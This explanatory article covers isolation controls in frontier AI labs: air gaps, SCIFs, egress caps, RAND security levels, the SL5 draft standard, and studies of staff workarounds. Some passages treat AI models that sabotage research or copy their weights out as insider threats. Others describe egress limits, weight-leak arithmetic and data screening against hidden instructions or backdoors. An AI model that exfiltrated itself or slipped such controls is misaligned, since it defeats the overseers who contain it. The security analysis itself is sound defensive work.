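# Isolation controls and researcher productivity in high-security computing and frontier AI development

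## What isolation controls are and where they interrupt work

Isolation controls are measures that cut computer systems, rooms or people off from outside networks, devices or colleagues. Intelligence agencies use them to prevent leaks of secrets, universities and hospitals to protect patient records, and operators of power stations and factories to keep intruders out of industrial control systems, the computers that run physical plant. Developers of the most capable AI systems have begun to adopt some of the same measures, chiefly to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and running it is cheap. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, and an estimated cost of half a cent or less to produce a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a trained model.

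Isolation controls that stop thieves also slow authorized staff. Most of the argument over isolation concerns how much the controls slow work and how people respond.

### The controls and the threats behind them

Organisations isolate systems because outsiders break in, insiders leak, and software sometimes acts beyond its permissions. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, distinguishes insiders from outsiders by authorisation. An insider has authorised access but uses it in a way that whoever granted it did not approve. Misbehaving software used to mean malicious code that an attacker had planted, but for AI developers it now includes the models they build. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, count AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves to outside systems as a distinct form of insider threat.

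An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and outside networks. It mainly keeps outsiders from getting in over the network, but it also keeps rogue software inside from using the network to send data out. Data can still cross an air gap, but not automatically. In Shirey's example, a person carries a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room. A controlled transfer is the approved procedure for moving data across the gap in either direction, and these transfers account for much of the burden of isolation.

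A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is an isolated space for storing, using, discussing and processing highly classified intelligence. GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2024), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, defines it as an area, a room, a group of rooms or a whole building. A SCIF can also be inside an aircraft or a submarine. An official inspects it and certifies that it meets the intelligence community's standards. Staff leave phones and most personal devices outside. The walls and locks keep out eavesdroppers, and the device rule makes it harder for an insider to photograph a screen.

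Compartmentalisation isolates people from one another by limiting each person's knowledge to what their own task requires. This reduces what a disloyal employee can take, as well as what an outsider can take after hijacking a loyal employee's account. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, 2026) treats it as the central principle for protecting the techniques and know-how behind AI models. Engineers can keep model weights on a few guarded servers, but training techniques are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories.

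An egress limit caps or blocks the data that can leave a system. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* reports that the AI developer has put preliminary egress limits around the environments that hold its model weights. These limits work because weights are large. RAND put those of frontier models in the terabytes. Two terabytes take about four and a half hours to leave over a one-gigabit-per-second link, but about six months over a link capped at one megabit per second. A 200-kilobyte chart still gets through the capped link in under two seconds. The limit slows a transfer equally whether it is made by a hacker, an employee or a model trying to copy itself. It does not protect a training technique that can be described in a paragraph, and it also holds up researchers who need to move large files for legitimate work. RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about the measure. Some thought it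 highly useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought it both ineffective and severely harmful to normal work.

Network separation bars work computers from the internet, usually for a whole office workforce. Singapore's government imposed it around 2016. Officials had to browse on separately issued laptops or their own devices, according to *Secure Internet Surfing*, a page from GovTech, the government's technology agency. The government wanted to protect citizens' data from attempts to extract it, so the browsing devices had no access to that data or to the official email system, according to GovInsider's *No, internet isn't blocked, says Singapore Government*.

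### One researcher, two systems

A hypothetical researcher trains and tests language models, some days at an ordinary connected workstation and other days on an air-gapped machine in a guarded room, where some of her colleagues belong to other compartments. This isolated setting is a composite, and few workplaces impose all of these controls at once.

*Entry and setup* is everything it takes to get a person into the isolated space and a working session onto the screen. A researcher goes through it every morning and again after each errand outside. Suppose her experiment crashes with an error message. At a connected workstation, she can paste the message into a search engine or an AI assistant and have a likely cause within a minute. In the guarded room, her phone is in a locker by the door, so she copies the message onto paper, character by character, and finds out whether the paper may leave,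 since error messages tend to contain file names. Then she goes out, searches, comes back through the door and logs in again. Officials in Singapore faced a mild version of this problem. One told Rice Media's *What is Life at Work Without the Internet?* that he often searched on his own phone, sometimes at extra charge, because waiting for a shared internet laptop took longer.

The fix for the crash is a newer version of a software package. On the connected machine, she types one command, which fetches the package and any others it depends on. Behind the air gap, she files a request. Someone downloads the package elsewhere, scans it, perhaps reads the code, and carries it across on a disk. If the package needs another one that nobody included, the process starts over. Material brought in this way is called an *import*, and for AI work imports include training data as well as software. Thiergart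 and colleagues propose holding all external data in a staging area until both an automated screen and a human reviewer have cleared it.

Even when the import desk works well, the software and machines inside the gap will usually be older than those outside. *Tool lag* is the delay before software available outside can be used inside, and old hardware adds to it. In *Protecting sensitive research data and meeting researchers needs*, which describes a protected research network at Duke University, DeLong, Ingham and colleagues (2017) complained that air-gapped systems confine researchers to methods the installed hardware can run, and that a well-equipped machine soon turns into a "woeful 'little box'". Some tools are never allowed inside. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, rule out AI coding assistants that send data to an outside vendor at the second-highest of their protection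 levels. A laboratory that builds such assistants can run its own inside the boundary, so the ban would hurt it less than it would hurt a firm that rents them.

By the afternoon the experiment works, and she wants to send a chart to a colleague. Normally she would drag it into a chat window. Now a reviewer has to check the chart before it leaves the isolated system, because an image file can carry hidden data and an axis label can give away a result. Printing it may not help, since exit screening in the same RAND framework can extend to bags, clothing, printouts and photographs. These controls fall under *exports*. If the colleague works in another compartment, he may also have no right to see the chart, even if it never leaves the building. That restriction falls under *communication*.

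Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe one such exchange at increasing levels of isolation. Their fictional Dr Chen, who chooses training data at an AI company, wants to know how a colleague's secret training recipe depends on the data. With no compartments, she messages him on Slack and he pastes the entire recipe into a channel that dozens of employees can read. With informal need-to-know rules, her manager asks his team leader, who sends back a summary. At the next level, the compartments have codewords, a cleared researcher writes a sanitised summary, and monitoring software logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between those two teams. The level after that adds approval by two people, separate encryption keys for each compartment, and a hidden marker that would trace a leaked copy to Dr Chen. At the top level, she does not know who works on the recipe. Her question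 goes through administrators who are not allowed to see technical content, two researchers draft the answer, a security officer reviews it, and she receives it on removable media at a handoff under a two-person rule.

The RAND paper uses this story to show, persuasively, how little an attacker would gain at each step. The story also fairly illustrates the work the controls add. Dr Chen's question to one colleague becomes work for at least four people besides her. Because the scenario is invented, it gives no figure for the hours involved, and it doesn't count the follow-up questions she decides are not worth asking. The paper acknowledges that barring staff from holding more than one top compartment is particularly hard on AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

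The researcher's last errand is to bring in a new hire. An open office would give the hire a laptop and an account on his first day, but an isolated one has to vet him, train him and have him sign a separate agreement for each compartment before he can do much work. The *staffing* burden includes this delay and the loss of people who never join. RAND's strictest security level would limit certain insights to people within a single national clearance system, such as cleared US persons. It would also forbid remote work on those insights, restrict travel and possibly house staff on site. A laboratory that recruits internationally would lose candidates to each of these rules. Inaccessible buildings also exclude people. GAO's auditors visited 22 SCIFs at nine facilities and found entry doors and workspaces that people with disabilities could not use. They also reported that agencies still struggled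 to approve medical devices and assistive technology for use inside.

### Hands-on time and waiting time

Each of the six channels (entry and setup, imports, exports, communication, staffing and tool lag) takes both hands-on time and waiting time. Hands-on time is the minutes a worker spends on a security step. Waiting time is the hours or days a worker is blocked until someone else completes a security step.

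| Channel | Hands-on time | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and setup | Lockers, doors, logins, retyping notes | A queue for a shared terminal or an escort |
| Imports | Writing the request, installing the package | Scanning and human review |
| Exports | Preparing a clean copy for release | The reviewer's decision |
| Communication | Writing a summary fit for another compartment | Permission to share, replies through go-betweens |
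| Staffing | Forms, interviews, training | Vetting before the hire can start |
| Tool lag | Doing by hand what a newer tool would do | The months until the tool or machine arrives |

Estimates of lost productivity vary greatly depending on whether they count the time a researcher spends carrying out a procedure or the time she spends waiting for a response. Suppose a package request takes ten minutes to write and three days to come back. Counting only the ten minutes understates the loss, but counting all three days overstates it if she has other work to do. The loss depends on how much other work she has and how many people are waiting on her blocked experiment. Extra reviewers will shorten the queue, but they won't save her the walk to the locker.

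### Workarounds, negligence and malice

On the third day of waiting, she remembers that the package is on her laptop at home, copies it to a memory stick and carries it in. This is a workaround, an unapproved way of getting legitimate work done despite a control. The memory stick is also shadow IT, which means devices, accounts or software that people use for work without the organisation's approval.

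She knowingly broke the rule to do her job. A negligent employee exposes information without meaning to, for example by leaving a drive on a train or describing a training method over drinks at a conference without thinking about who is listening. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rank this kind of inadvertent sharing among the major risks to AI know-how, and say technical controls alone cannot deal with it. A malicious employee wants to cause harm, or wants what a rival or a foreign service will pay for it.

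Formal security vocabulary doesn't separate these cases clearly. Shirey defines an attack as an intentional attempt to evade a system's security services and violate its policy. Read literally, that includes the researcher with her memory stick, although he also calls an attack an "assault" and plainly had an enemy in mind. The damage may be just as bad whatever the motive, since a memory stick can carry an infection without its owner knowing. But the remedy depends on the motive. Surveillance may catch the thief and training may help the careless, but an employer who wants the researcher to stop has to address the three-day queue.

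A permitted workaround can differ only slightly from a violation. According to GovTech, Singapore's policy let officials browse on personal devices, so the man who searched on his phone broke no rule. He would have broken one if he had used the same phone to photograph an internal document to avoid some retyping.

### RAND's five levels and the quarrel over cost

AI developers and their critics usually measure strictness on a scale of five security levels that RAND drew up after interviewing 32 experts. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) should stop amateurs, SL2 most opportunistic professionals, and SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 should stop most routine operations by leading state-backed groups. SL5 is for the few top-priority operations by the most capable states, and RAND says only that such a system could "plausibly be claimed" to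 thwart most of them.

Heavier isolation begins at SL4, which builds output limits into hardware and bans unauthorised devices. RAND expected this level to require "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency than previous levels". SL5 keeps all weights outside production use on a completely isolated network, and staff may not plug an outside device into that network even to debug a critical fault. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach. Thiergart and colleagues try to specify it in their draft.

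RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed more about the higher levels, especially about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and culture. Some insisted that weights could never be safe unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted for the later study disagreed less. Whether they emphasised the need for strong protection or its drawbacks, they generally acknowledged both, but they could not agree on whether the benefits outweighed the drawbacks in a given organisation.

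The lost productivity may be worth accepting when the alternative is that a hostile state steals the model. It may instead cause security failures, if employees have limited patience for obstruction (some security researchers call this a "compliance budget") and start carrying in memory sticks once it runs out. Or much of it may come from poor design, which better tools and faster reviewers could fix. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page describing the project behind the draft standard, sets the goal of reaching SL5 "while also maintaining productivity and national competitiveness". People disagree about whether this is possible.

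## The view that strict isolation is worth its cost

Supporters of strict isolation rarely deny that it is burdensome. They argue that losing a frontier model to a hostile state would do far more harm, and that no less burdensome defence would stop such a state from taking it. Their account of the attackers comes from RAND's 2024 report. The SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group founded in March 2025, has based a draft standard on that account, and a few researchers want to bring SCIFs into AI research.

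RAND and the task force differ in how far they commit to this view. RAND described what it would take to stop each class of attacker but left open which models deserve that much protection. The task force writes on its page at the Institute for Security and Technology, "A safe future routes through strong security and containment of frontier AI development." It also predicts there that, on the default path, automated AI research will probably arrive before SL5 does.

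### A thousand experts and one open path

SL5 has to withstand an operation comparable to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. Some of them write attack software, while others recruit spies or break into buildings. Their expertise is years ahead of anything public, and they can use infrastructure and access that their government has built up over decades. The next class of operation down in RAND's ranking involves about 100 people working for a year with $10 million. The most capable states can carry out more than 100 of these smaller operations a year but only a handful of the largest, so the argument for SL5 depends on a frontier model being among a state's top targets.

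Such a state can find or buy a software flaw once and use it against several targets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, on average, 6.9 years pass between when an exploit developer discovers an unknown flaw and when someone else discloses it. Even a laboratory that keeps all its software up to date is exposed to the flaw during those years.

RAND catalogued 38 methods that could help a thief reach model weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Many of them work without the others, so a laboratory can encrypt its main copy of a model, post guards at the door and still lose the weights because someone left a second copy on a less secure server. As a rough illustration, suppose an attacker can try 38 separate routes and the laboratory blocks each one 98 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98³⁸, or about 54 per cent.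 This shows why supporters of strict isolation would rather remove routes altogether than guard each one a little better. The figure is not a forecast, because real attacks combine several methods and their chances of success are not independent.

A network connection is the obvious route to remove because attackers can use it both to break in and to take the weights out. They can probe the system from abroad as often as they like without risking arrest. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice were not enough to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

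An air gap alone would not be enough either. The same catalogue includes attacks that cross air gaps, and the experts gave the strongest attackers a more than 80 per cent chance of making progress by bribing, extorting or planting staff at a technology company with only basic security. The case for disconnecting the network is therefore also a case for guarding buildings, vetting staff and inspecting whatever is brought in.

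The experts who spoke to RAND disagreed about whether these measures would work. Some said SL3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. If either group is right, the extra isolation adds little protection. The case for SL5 depends on very strict isolation stopping attacks that ordinary corporate security would not. Public evidence is not enough to establish whether it would, because states keep their most capable operations secret.

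### Why nobody can recall a stolen model

A company cannot delete a copy of its model from someone else's computers the way it can change a stolen password or close an abusive customer's account. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, researchers at Palisade Research and the University of Oxford, point to two leaks. In January 2024 a large language model from the French company Mistral appeared online, reportedly through an employee of a firm with which Mistral had shared it. Meta had planned to release its LLaMA model gradually to researchers and partners, but the weights were on the message board 4chan a week after the announcement.

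These cases show that a leak is permanent. They are weaker evidence of a threat from attackers with billion-dollar budgets, since Volkov and colleagues blame both leaks on human disclosure. They also don't show catastrophic harm, and the LLaMA leak led to much more work on open models. The argument for SL5 is about later, more dangerous systems.

In *Security*, a talk she gave as co-lead of the task force, Thiergart (2025) said that someone who stole such a system could remove the safety training the developer had added before release. The developer would also have no control over who used the model or for what.

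One objection to strict isolation is that rivals catch up anyway. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, so the lead gained by stealing a model shrinks over time. Thiergart replied that a close race makes sabotage more attractive, because once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, progress could compound so fast that a laboratory set back at the wrong moment never recovers. She did not claim to know whether a delay of days would be enough or whether it would take months. This part of the case is the most speculative, but it explains why the task force wants to protect the integrity of models and training data as well as the secrecy of weights.

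Thiergart also said in her talk that no specification could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, and that strong containment would only allow time to find better solutions. The draft standard has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, because defences against states are expected to provide much of the same protection.

### The outer network and the enclaves inside it

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the March 2026 draft mainly for a laboratory that is close to automating its own research. They expect such a laboratory to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. That assumption makes heavy isolation look more affordable, because the draft's outermost requirement is an air-gapped network for all development, training and internal use of the protected models, with nothing the public can reach.

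The outer network may join several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco. Links between sites pass through two encryption devices in series, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The air gap slows researchers' searches and software imports, and it prevents them from working from home on a protected project. It also complicates selling access to a protected model. Thiergart listed as an open question whether a laboratory could keep running its model for users at SL5. RAND had proposed sealed hardware that would answer queries but could never release the weights, though it knew of no existing example.

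The outer network contains Weight Enclaves, smaller air-gapped networks that hold the weights. All work that needs direct access to the weights happens there: training, fine-tuning, running the model, and interpretability research, which examines how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. The draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves, and software must be authorised, tested and cryptographically signed before it can run there.

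The ban disrupts debugging and interpretability work most. An interpretability researcher usually runs a line of code, checks the model's internal values, changes the line and runs it again, perhaps a hundred times in an afternoon. If every new version needs testing and signing, she may have to wait each time. RAND had already warned that popular debugging and interpretability tools would break SL3's rules because they give full access to the weights. But one of the alternatives it permitted let engineers run any code they liked on an isolated machine in a secured room. The task force's draft is stricter and forbids this even behind two air gaps.

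Experiments that do not touch protected weights face fewer restrictions. In the outer network, people and AI models may run code that has not passed full human review if it stays in a confined machine with few privileges. A laboratory could therefore move much of its early work on small models out of the enclaves. Researchers would face the full restrictions when they took an idea from a small model to the one with protected weights.

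### The limit on outbound data

Hardware at the edge of each enclave caps the rate at which data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues treat this cap as the last line of defence, meant to hold even when an intruder controls machines inside the enclave undetected. They have not specified the rate, but RAND proposed for its own version of SL5 that no more than 50 gigabytes a month should leave the isolated network by any means, including disks and paper.

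At that rate a two-terabyte model would take 40 months to leak. A thief could finish sooner, because an imperfect copy is enough. Weights stored at 16 bits each still work fairly well when rounded to 4 bits, which cuts the theft to ten months. RAND advised defenders to assume that the useful part of a model is at least ten times smaller than the file, which would cut it to four months at most. A laboratory that follows this advice has to set a lower cap, which holds back more legitimate data.

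The cap slows the export of results, especially for researchers who study large volumes of model output or internal measurements. Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to send less data. The enclave could summarise results before sending them, or remove the model's written reasoning from its answers. It could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which less capable models in the outer network would then carry out. These measures save bandwidth but hinder some research, because written reasoning is often what safety researchers most want to read, and an averaged score can hide an unusual run that deserves attention. Researchers could examine the full output inside the enclave instead, but the ban on interactive coding would apply there.

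The authors say a laboratory will need other controls if weights ever stop being much larger than the results researchers need to take out.

### Training across several sites

The largest drawback that Thiergart and colleagues concede is that isolation limits how models can be trained. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and enclaves may not connect directly over a network. Any data above the bandwidth limit must be moved between them on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues write that geographically distributed training "may prove infeasible under this constraint", or may need very different methods.

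A bandwidth cap that makes it impractical to steal a model's weights also makes it impractical to train the model across several sites by conventional methods. At each training step, every site processes different data and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers specifying how each weight should change. The sites then combine their gradients and update the model before the next step. An uncompressed gradient has one number per weight, so it is about as large as the model. Over the one-megabit link, a single full exchange of gradients for a two-terabyte model would take six months, as long as leaking the weights, and a conventional training run needs many thousands of exchanges.

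Compression and less frequent exchanges would help, but they would have to cut traffic between sites enormously to be enough. The only workaround in the draft, described there as speculative, is a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which couriers carry gradients between sites once a day. The draft's main open questions include whether long-distance links could ever be secure against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Until someone answers that, a developer with chips spread over distant sites would have to fit each protected run into a single site.

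### Buildings, people and incoming data

The draft's building rules come from the US government's standards for SCIFs. Anyone using the outer network must do so from a Red Zone, a sealed space with shielding against radio leakage, interlocking doors and, wherever safety codes allow, no windows. The rules ban wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video conferencing. Collaboration suffers most, since a researcher cannot video call a colleague in another city from her desk to talk through a graph. The company's security chief certifies the building, and the draft raises the question of whether such private certification gives meaningful assurance.

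Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and at the top two levels there are also interviews with the employee and people who know them. Staff must report foreign contacts from the third level up, give notice of travel from the fourth, and accept restrictions on later employment at the fifth. Rescreening happens every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. These rules slow hiring. They also slow moves between teams, because a role at a higher level triggers new checks.

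The draft's fifth and highest access level is meant for custodians of the weights, but only people at that level may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and every terminal on the outer network is in a Red Zone. Read literally, the draft requires researchers who never touch the weights either to pass a custodian's vetting or to be escorted by a custodian all day. A laboratory would have to vet most of its research staff to the top level or use its most trusted people as escorts. The task force cannot want either outcome, and a later version will probably have to change the rule.

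Two-person rules add to the burden on researchers. At least two authorised people must be present in a Red Zone at all times, so an engineer whose training run crashes at 3 a.m. cannot go in alone to restart it. Sensitive operations on protected models also need two approvals, one of them from a custodian.

Staff in the staging area screen any outside data a model might take in, including training sets, test questions, prompts, code and images, because an attacker could hide instructions or a backdoor in any of it. This slows a researcher who wants to try a new dataset or run a newly published benchmark, and the delay depends on how much of the data a person must review. In the overview of their standard, Thiergart and colleagues imply that people review all of it, but in the detailed controls people review only what an automated detector has flagged, and possibly just a sample of that. Only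 the narrower version is practical, since nobody could read a whole modern training set. Thiergart and colleagues also concede that the best available detectors are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so for now a laboratory would accept the delay without getting reliable protection from them.

### SCIFs for outside auditors

Volkov and colleagues make a more modest proposal, which is to have outside auditors test models for dangerous behaviour inside a SCIF. These auditors need deep access to the model. If a company only lets them send queries over the internet, their tests stay shallow and interpretability work becomes almost impossible. If it sends them the weights, it risks another leak like Mistral's. Inside a SCIF, auditors can work on the full model as they please, but they can't take paper or storage devices in or out.

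Researchers who can send only queries today would be able to do more under this kind of isolation. Volkov and colleagues hope it would also give academics access to frontier models, since each SCIF would need enough computing power to run them. They suggest placing SCIFs in universities and in cities with many AI companies, or sharing existing ones. For research inside a company, they propose a less strict control, a laptop with no usable ports that serves only as a screen and keyboard for a remote system.

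They name two drawbacks of a SCIF, upkeep and inconvenience, but believe that one could easily be cost-effective. In a footnote, however, they ask whether working in one would cut an auditor's productivity by 20 per cent, by a factor of two or by a factor of ten, and leave the question for later. The proposal looks worthwhile if the loss is 20 per cent, but a tenfold loss would stretch a one-month audit to ten months, by which time the company may have replaced the model.

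### Controls without measurements

The whole case for strict isolation has the same gap. Thiergart and colleagues specify what a laboratory must build and forbid, down to the attenuation of a server rack in decibels, but they do not measure the effects on research. They don't estimate how long researchers would wait for a program to be signed, or how many experiments would never happen. Outsiders cannot work out the burden either, because the bandwidth limit is still blank. Critics can fairly say that nobody should judge strict isolation worthwhile before knowing how much it would hinder research.

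The authors reply that this is a first draft, that they want both strong security and effective operations, and that "evidence that changes our assessment may change the requirements". There are signs that they mean it. Thiergart had said in 2025 that government-style compartmentalisation would impose "prohibitive productivity costs", that official clearances were too slow for the industry, and that few engineers would move to the desert to work beside a data centre. The draft instead leaves room for rapid experiments outside the enclaves, relies on private vetting and permits city offices. Some of these concessions weaken the protection. The authors call private vetting "inherently limited", and they may need the government's help to make it adequate against the attackers they assume.

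Supporters can also argue that the security benefit of isolation is as hard to measure as its effect on productivity. RAND's feasibility scores are for attacks on a company with basic security, and nobody has estimated how much each added control reduces the chance of theft. A laboratory that waited for good estimates of both might have its model stolen first.

That is a good reason to start before the evidence is complete, but it applies more to some measures than to others. If signing turns out to take too long, a laboratory can hire more reviewers or relax the rule within weeks, but it is harder to move a training centre or redesign a chip. This first version of the standard concentrates on requirements that take years to prepare, so laboratories that follow it would commit to the least reversible ones before anyone has measured their downsides.

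## The view that costly isolation defeats itself

Supporters of strict isolation accept lost working time in exchange for protection. Some researchers in usable security, the study of how people cope with security measures in practice, argue that the lost time also weakens the protection. Staff quietly bypass rules that take too much effort, so the organisation keeps maintaining controls that no longer work. If these researchers are right, a laboratory that adopted every measure in the SL5 draft could be easier to steal from than one with fewer rules that staff follow.

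### A limited supply of effort

The argument takes its theory from *The Compliance Budget* (2008), for which Beautement, Sasse and Wonham asked 17 employees of two large commercial organisations why they did or did not follow security policies. The employees weighed the drawbacks and benefits they saw in complying, both for themselves and for the organisation. They would put only so much effort into security that did not obviously help them do their jobs, a limit the paper calls the compliance budget. Every security task uses some of this budget, and an employee who has used it up has reached the "compliance threshold", beyond which she no longer has the will to follow official rules.

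Besides the time a security measure takes, *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the theory, lists mental effort, delays, failed attempts and having to restart an interrupted task. According to the slides, the burden an employee perceives matters more than the burden an observer could measure. A 20-second step that seems pointless may therefore use up more patience than a two-minute step whose purpose is obvious.

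The theory allows that punishment may have some effect. Beautement and colleagues included monitoring and sanctions among the influences on an employee's decision, along with system design, workplace culture and her awareness of the risks. But 17 interviews can only suggest how people reason, not establish how large the budget is or whether people stop complying at a threshold rather than getting gradually sloppier.

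### Passwords and the spiral of stricter rules

Nine years earlier, *Users Are Not the Enemy* (Adams and Sasse, 1999) had described how tighter rules can make security worse. Adams and Sasse collected 139 questionnaires, about half from a technology company and the rest from users around the world, and then interviewed 30 people at that company and at a construction firm. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank.

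Employees blamed the rules for their insecure password habits. One said he had to write his password down because the company made him change it every month. Others picked simple passwords or numbered them in sequence. Security staff saw this as carelessness and introduced stricter mechanisms, which demanded more effort and led to more evasion. Adams and Sasse also found that people who got round one rule had less respect for the others. At the technology company, staff who worked in groups were required to use individual passwords, but they found this unworkable and shared them. Some of these users could come to see all password rules as pointless.

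The company had insisted on individual passwords partly so that it could trace who did what. One user told the interviewers that he borrowed colleagues' passwords for certain transactions so that they would get the blame if anything went wrong. The company's logs would have attributed some actions to the wrong people, even though every name in them was valid.

Staff at the construction firm, where computer and building security were poor and the threats were obvious, took exemplary care of their passwords. This fits the benefit side of the theory, in which people put up with more when they believe in the danger. AI researchers who think a foreign state wants their model may tolerate more than the office workers in these studies did, at least for controls they can connect to that threat.

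### How teams make their own rules

The fullest account of what employees do instead of complying comes from Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse (2014), in *Learning from "Shadow Security"*. They analysed 118 interviews, of about 50 minutes each, with staff of a large multinational in Britain and the United States. All 118 understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they actively protected it. Yet many of them broke the rules:

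| What employees reported | Number out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Security mechanisms blocked their main task | 53 |
| They used unapproved practices to get past such blocks | 43 |
| Slow IT support sometimes forced them to find their own solutions | 38 |
| They wrote down passwords for rarely used systems | 37 |
| Staff used colleagues' accounts while waiting for access | 13 |
| They kept local copies of files because the remote connection was poor | 12 |

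One employee described a new team member who waited about four months for access to the systems and used other people's logins in the meantime. By then he was about to leave. Another employee was waiting for outside documents that the company's filter had blocked. A third had learned a "first trick" for such cases, which was to ask the sender to change the file extension. An isolated laboratory would face both kinds of delay, in staffing and in importing files.

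Kirlappos and colleagues use the term shadow security for such practices, which are unofficial measures that employees devise when they think they can't follow the official ones but still want to protect the organisation. One man copied files to an unencrypted memory stick because it was quicker, then deleted them from the stick. He thought deleting them reduced the risk, and perhaps it did a little, but deleted files can often be recovered. Unlike plain rule-breaking, shadow security is meant to protect the organisation, so a manager can approve of it in good conscience.

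Managers in this company did approve of it. They decided who could see what, answered security questions and passed on their own habits. The three managers in the sample had received no security training. Fifty-seven employees said they made sense of security messages through their manager or colleagues, so each team could settle on its own version of the policy. The central security staff saw little of this, and Kirlappos and colleagues warn that such staff may take a lack of complaints as proof that all is well. Eight employees said the concerns they reported seemed to go unnoticed.

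The interviewers recruited through the company newsletter and took the first 120 people to reply, so the counts do not give the rate of rule-breaking in the whole workforce. The counts could be too high if frustrated staff were more eager to talk, or too low because the interviewers asked about policies and did not press anyone to confess.

A target for the use of AI tools has since produced similarly misleading figures. *When Less Is More* (2026) examines a rule that employees submit 200 queries a month to an AI assistant. Monthly counts bunched at the target, and many employees rushed to reach it as the deadline approached. The rule got previously inactive people to try the tool, but a manager who looked only at how many had reached 200 would have badly overestimated how much they used it for work. A security chief who counts completed forms or signed declarations can overestimate compliance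 in the same way.

### Hospital staff and the five-minute timeout

The most vivid evidence comes from hospitals. For *Workarounds to Computer Access in Healthcare Organizations*, Koppel, Smith and colleagues interviewed and observed hundreds of medical workers, followed clinicians through their shifts, and spoke to 19 security and IT specialists and executives. They concluded that workarounds were "the norm, rather than the exception", usually went unpunished, and were often taught as correct practice. This study also comes from a separate team. Sasse co-wrote the three studies above and the diary study below, so those four are less independent of one another than their number suggests.

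At one hospital, sensors logged a user out when nobody was near the computer, so clinicians covered the sensors with styrofoam cups. At another, the most junior member of a medical team had the job of pressing the space bar on everyone's keyboard to keep the sessions from timing out. Staff wrote the code for a locked supply room on its door so that no colleague would be stuck outside in an emergency.

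Some rules were impossible to follow. Nurses had to record the minute at which a patient entered the operating room, but the computer was two minutes' walk away and the software rejected future times, so they couldn't enter the time in advance. They stayed logged in with the monitor off and came back afterwards to enter it. Trainee doctors changed departments every 30 days, and their access rights had to change just as often. A doctor could lose access to a former patient's record just when a colleague wanted advice. Compartments in an AI laboratory would cause the same problem whenever researchers moved between projects.

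These workarounds led to harm. Physicians ordered drugs for the wrong patient at computers that colleagues had left logged in, and a technician used a physician's PIN to create fake reports. Koppel and colleagues do not estimate how often such things happened or compare them with the harm that the controls prevented. Their evidence establishes that conscientious professionals bypass security openly and collectively, but not that the hospitals would have been safer with looser rules. Clinicians with sick patients also have a stronger reason to break rules than researchers with stalled experiments.

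### Researchers who gave up the work instead

*Authentication Diary Study* (Steves, Chisnell and colleagues, 2014) is the founding study whose setting most resembles an AI laboratory. It asked staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write down every time they had to prove their identity during 24 hours. Of 25 volunteers, 23 produced usable diaries, and 16 of these were researchers. Participants recorded an average of 23 authentications each. The true number was probably higher, since many left out logins outside work.

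Computers locked after 15 idle minutes, and participants resented having to unlock them repeatedly. Logging in from home required a user name, a PIN and a code that changed every 60 seconds, then the user name again and a password. If the code expired midway, the user had to start again. In a later paper on the diaries, Sasse and colleagues cite an earlier result that fits the experience of NIST's staff: people were unwilling to spend one minute logging in to a system they wanted for only a couple of minutes.

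NIST's staff mostly responded in milder ways than the clinicians. They used password managers, kept written notes somewhere safe or set similar passwords on several systems. Some gave up on extra tasks, such as working from home in the evening. Steves and colleagues rightly treat this avoidance as a loss to the organisation, but it doesn't let an intruder in. A control defeats itself only when people who run out of patience stop following the rule, and the diaries suggest that researchers in a government agency often give up the work instead.

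### Adding controls one at a time

Suppose the researcher who moves between a connected workstation and a guarded room will spend 45 minutes a day on security steps that don't help her work. This budget and the times below are invented, apart from the 23 daily logins, which come from the NIST average. Her employer adds one control after another:

| Control | Minutes added per day | Running total |
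|---|---|---|
| 23 logins at 20 seconds each | 8 | 8 |
| Four trips through the lockers and doors at 4 minutes each | 16 | 24 |
| One request to import software | 12 | 36 |
| Preparing one chart for release | 6 | 42 |
| A shorter screen timeout, causing 15 more logins | 5 | 47 |

The last change is the smallest, and whoever proposed it could fairly have called it negligible, but it takes her over the threshold. She can't switch off the timeout or walk through a locked door, so she skips the import request, which is the easiest step to avoid and the one that saves her the most time. From then on she carries software in on a memory stick and spends 35 minutes a day on security. The laboratory wanted to stop passers-by from reading her screen, and as a result it no longer inspects the code she brings in.

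If a deadline cuts her budget to 30 minutes, she crosses the threshold when the import request is added, two controls earlier than she otherwise would. The table also leaves out waiting time, which may annoy her far more than the minutes it includes.

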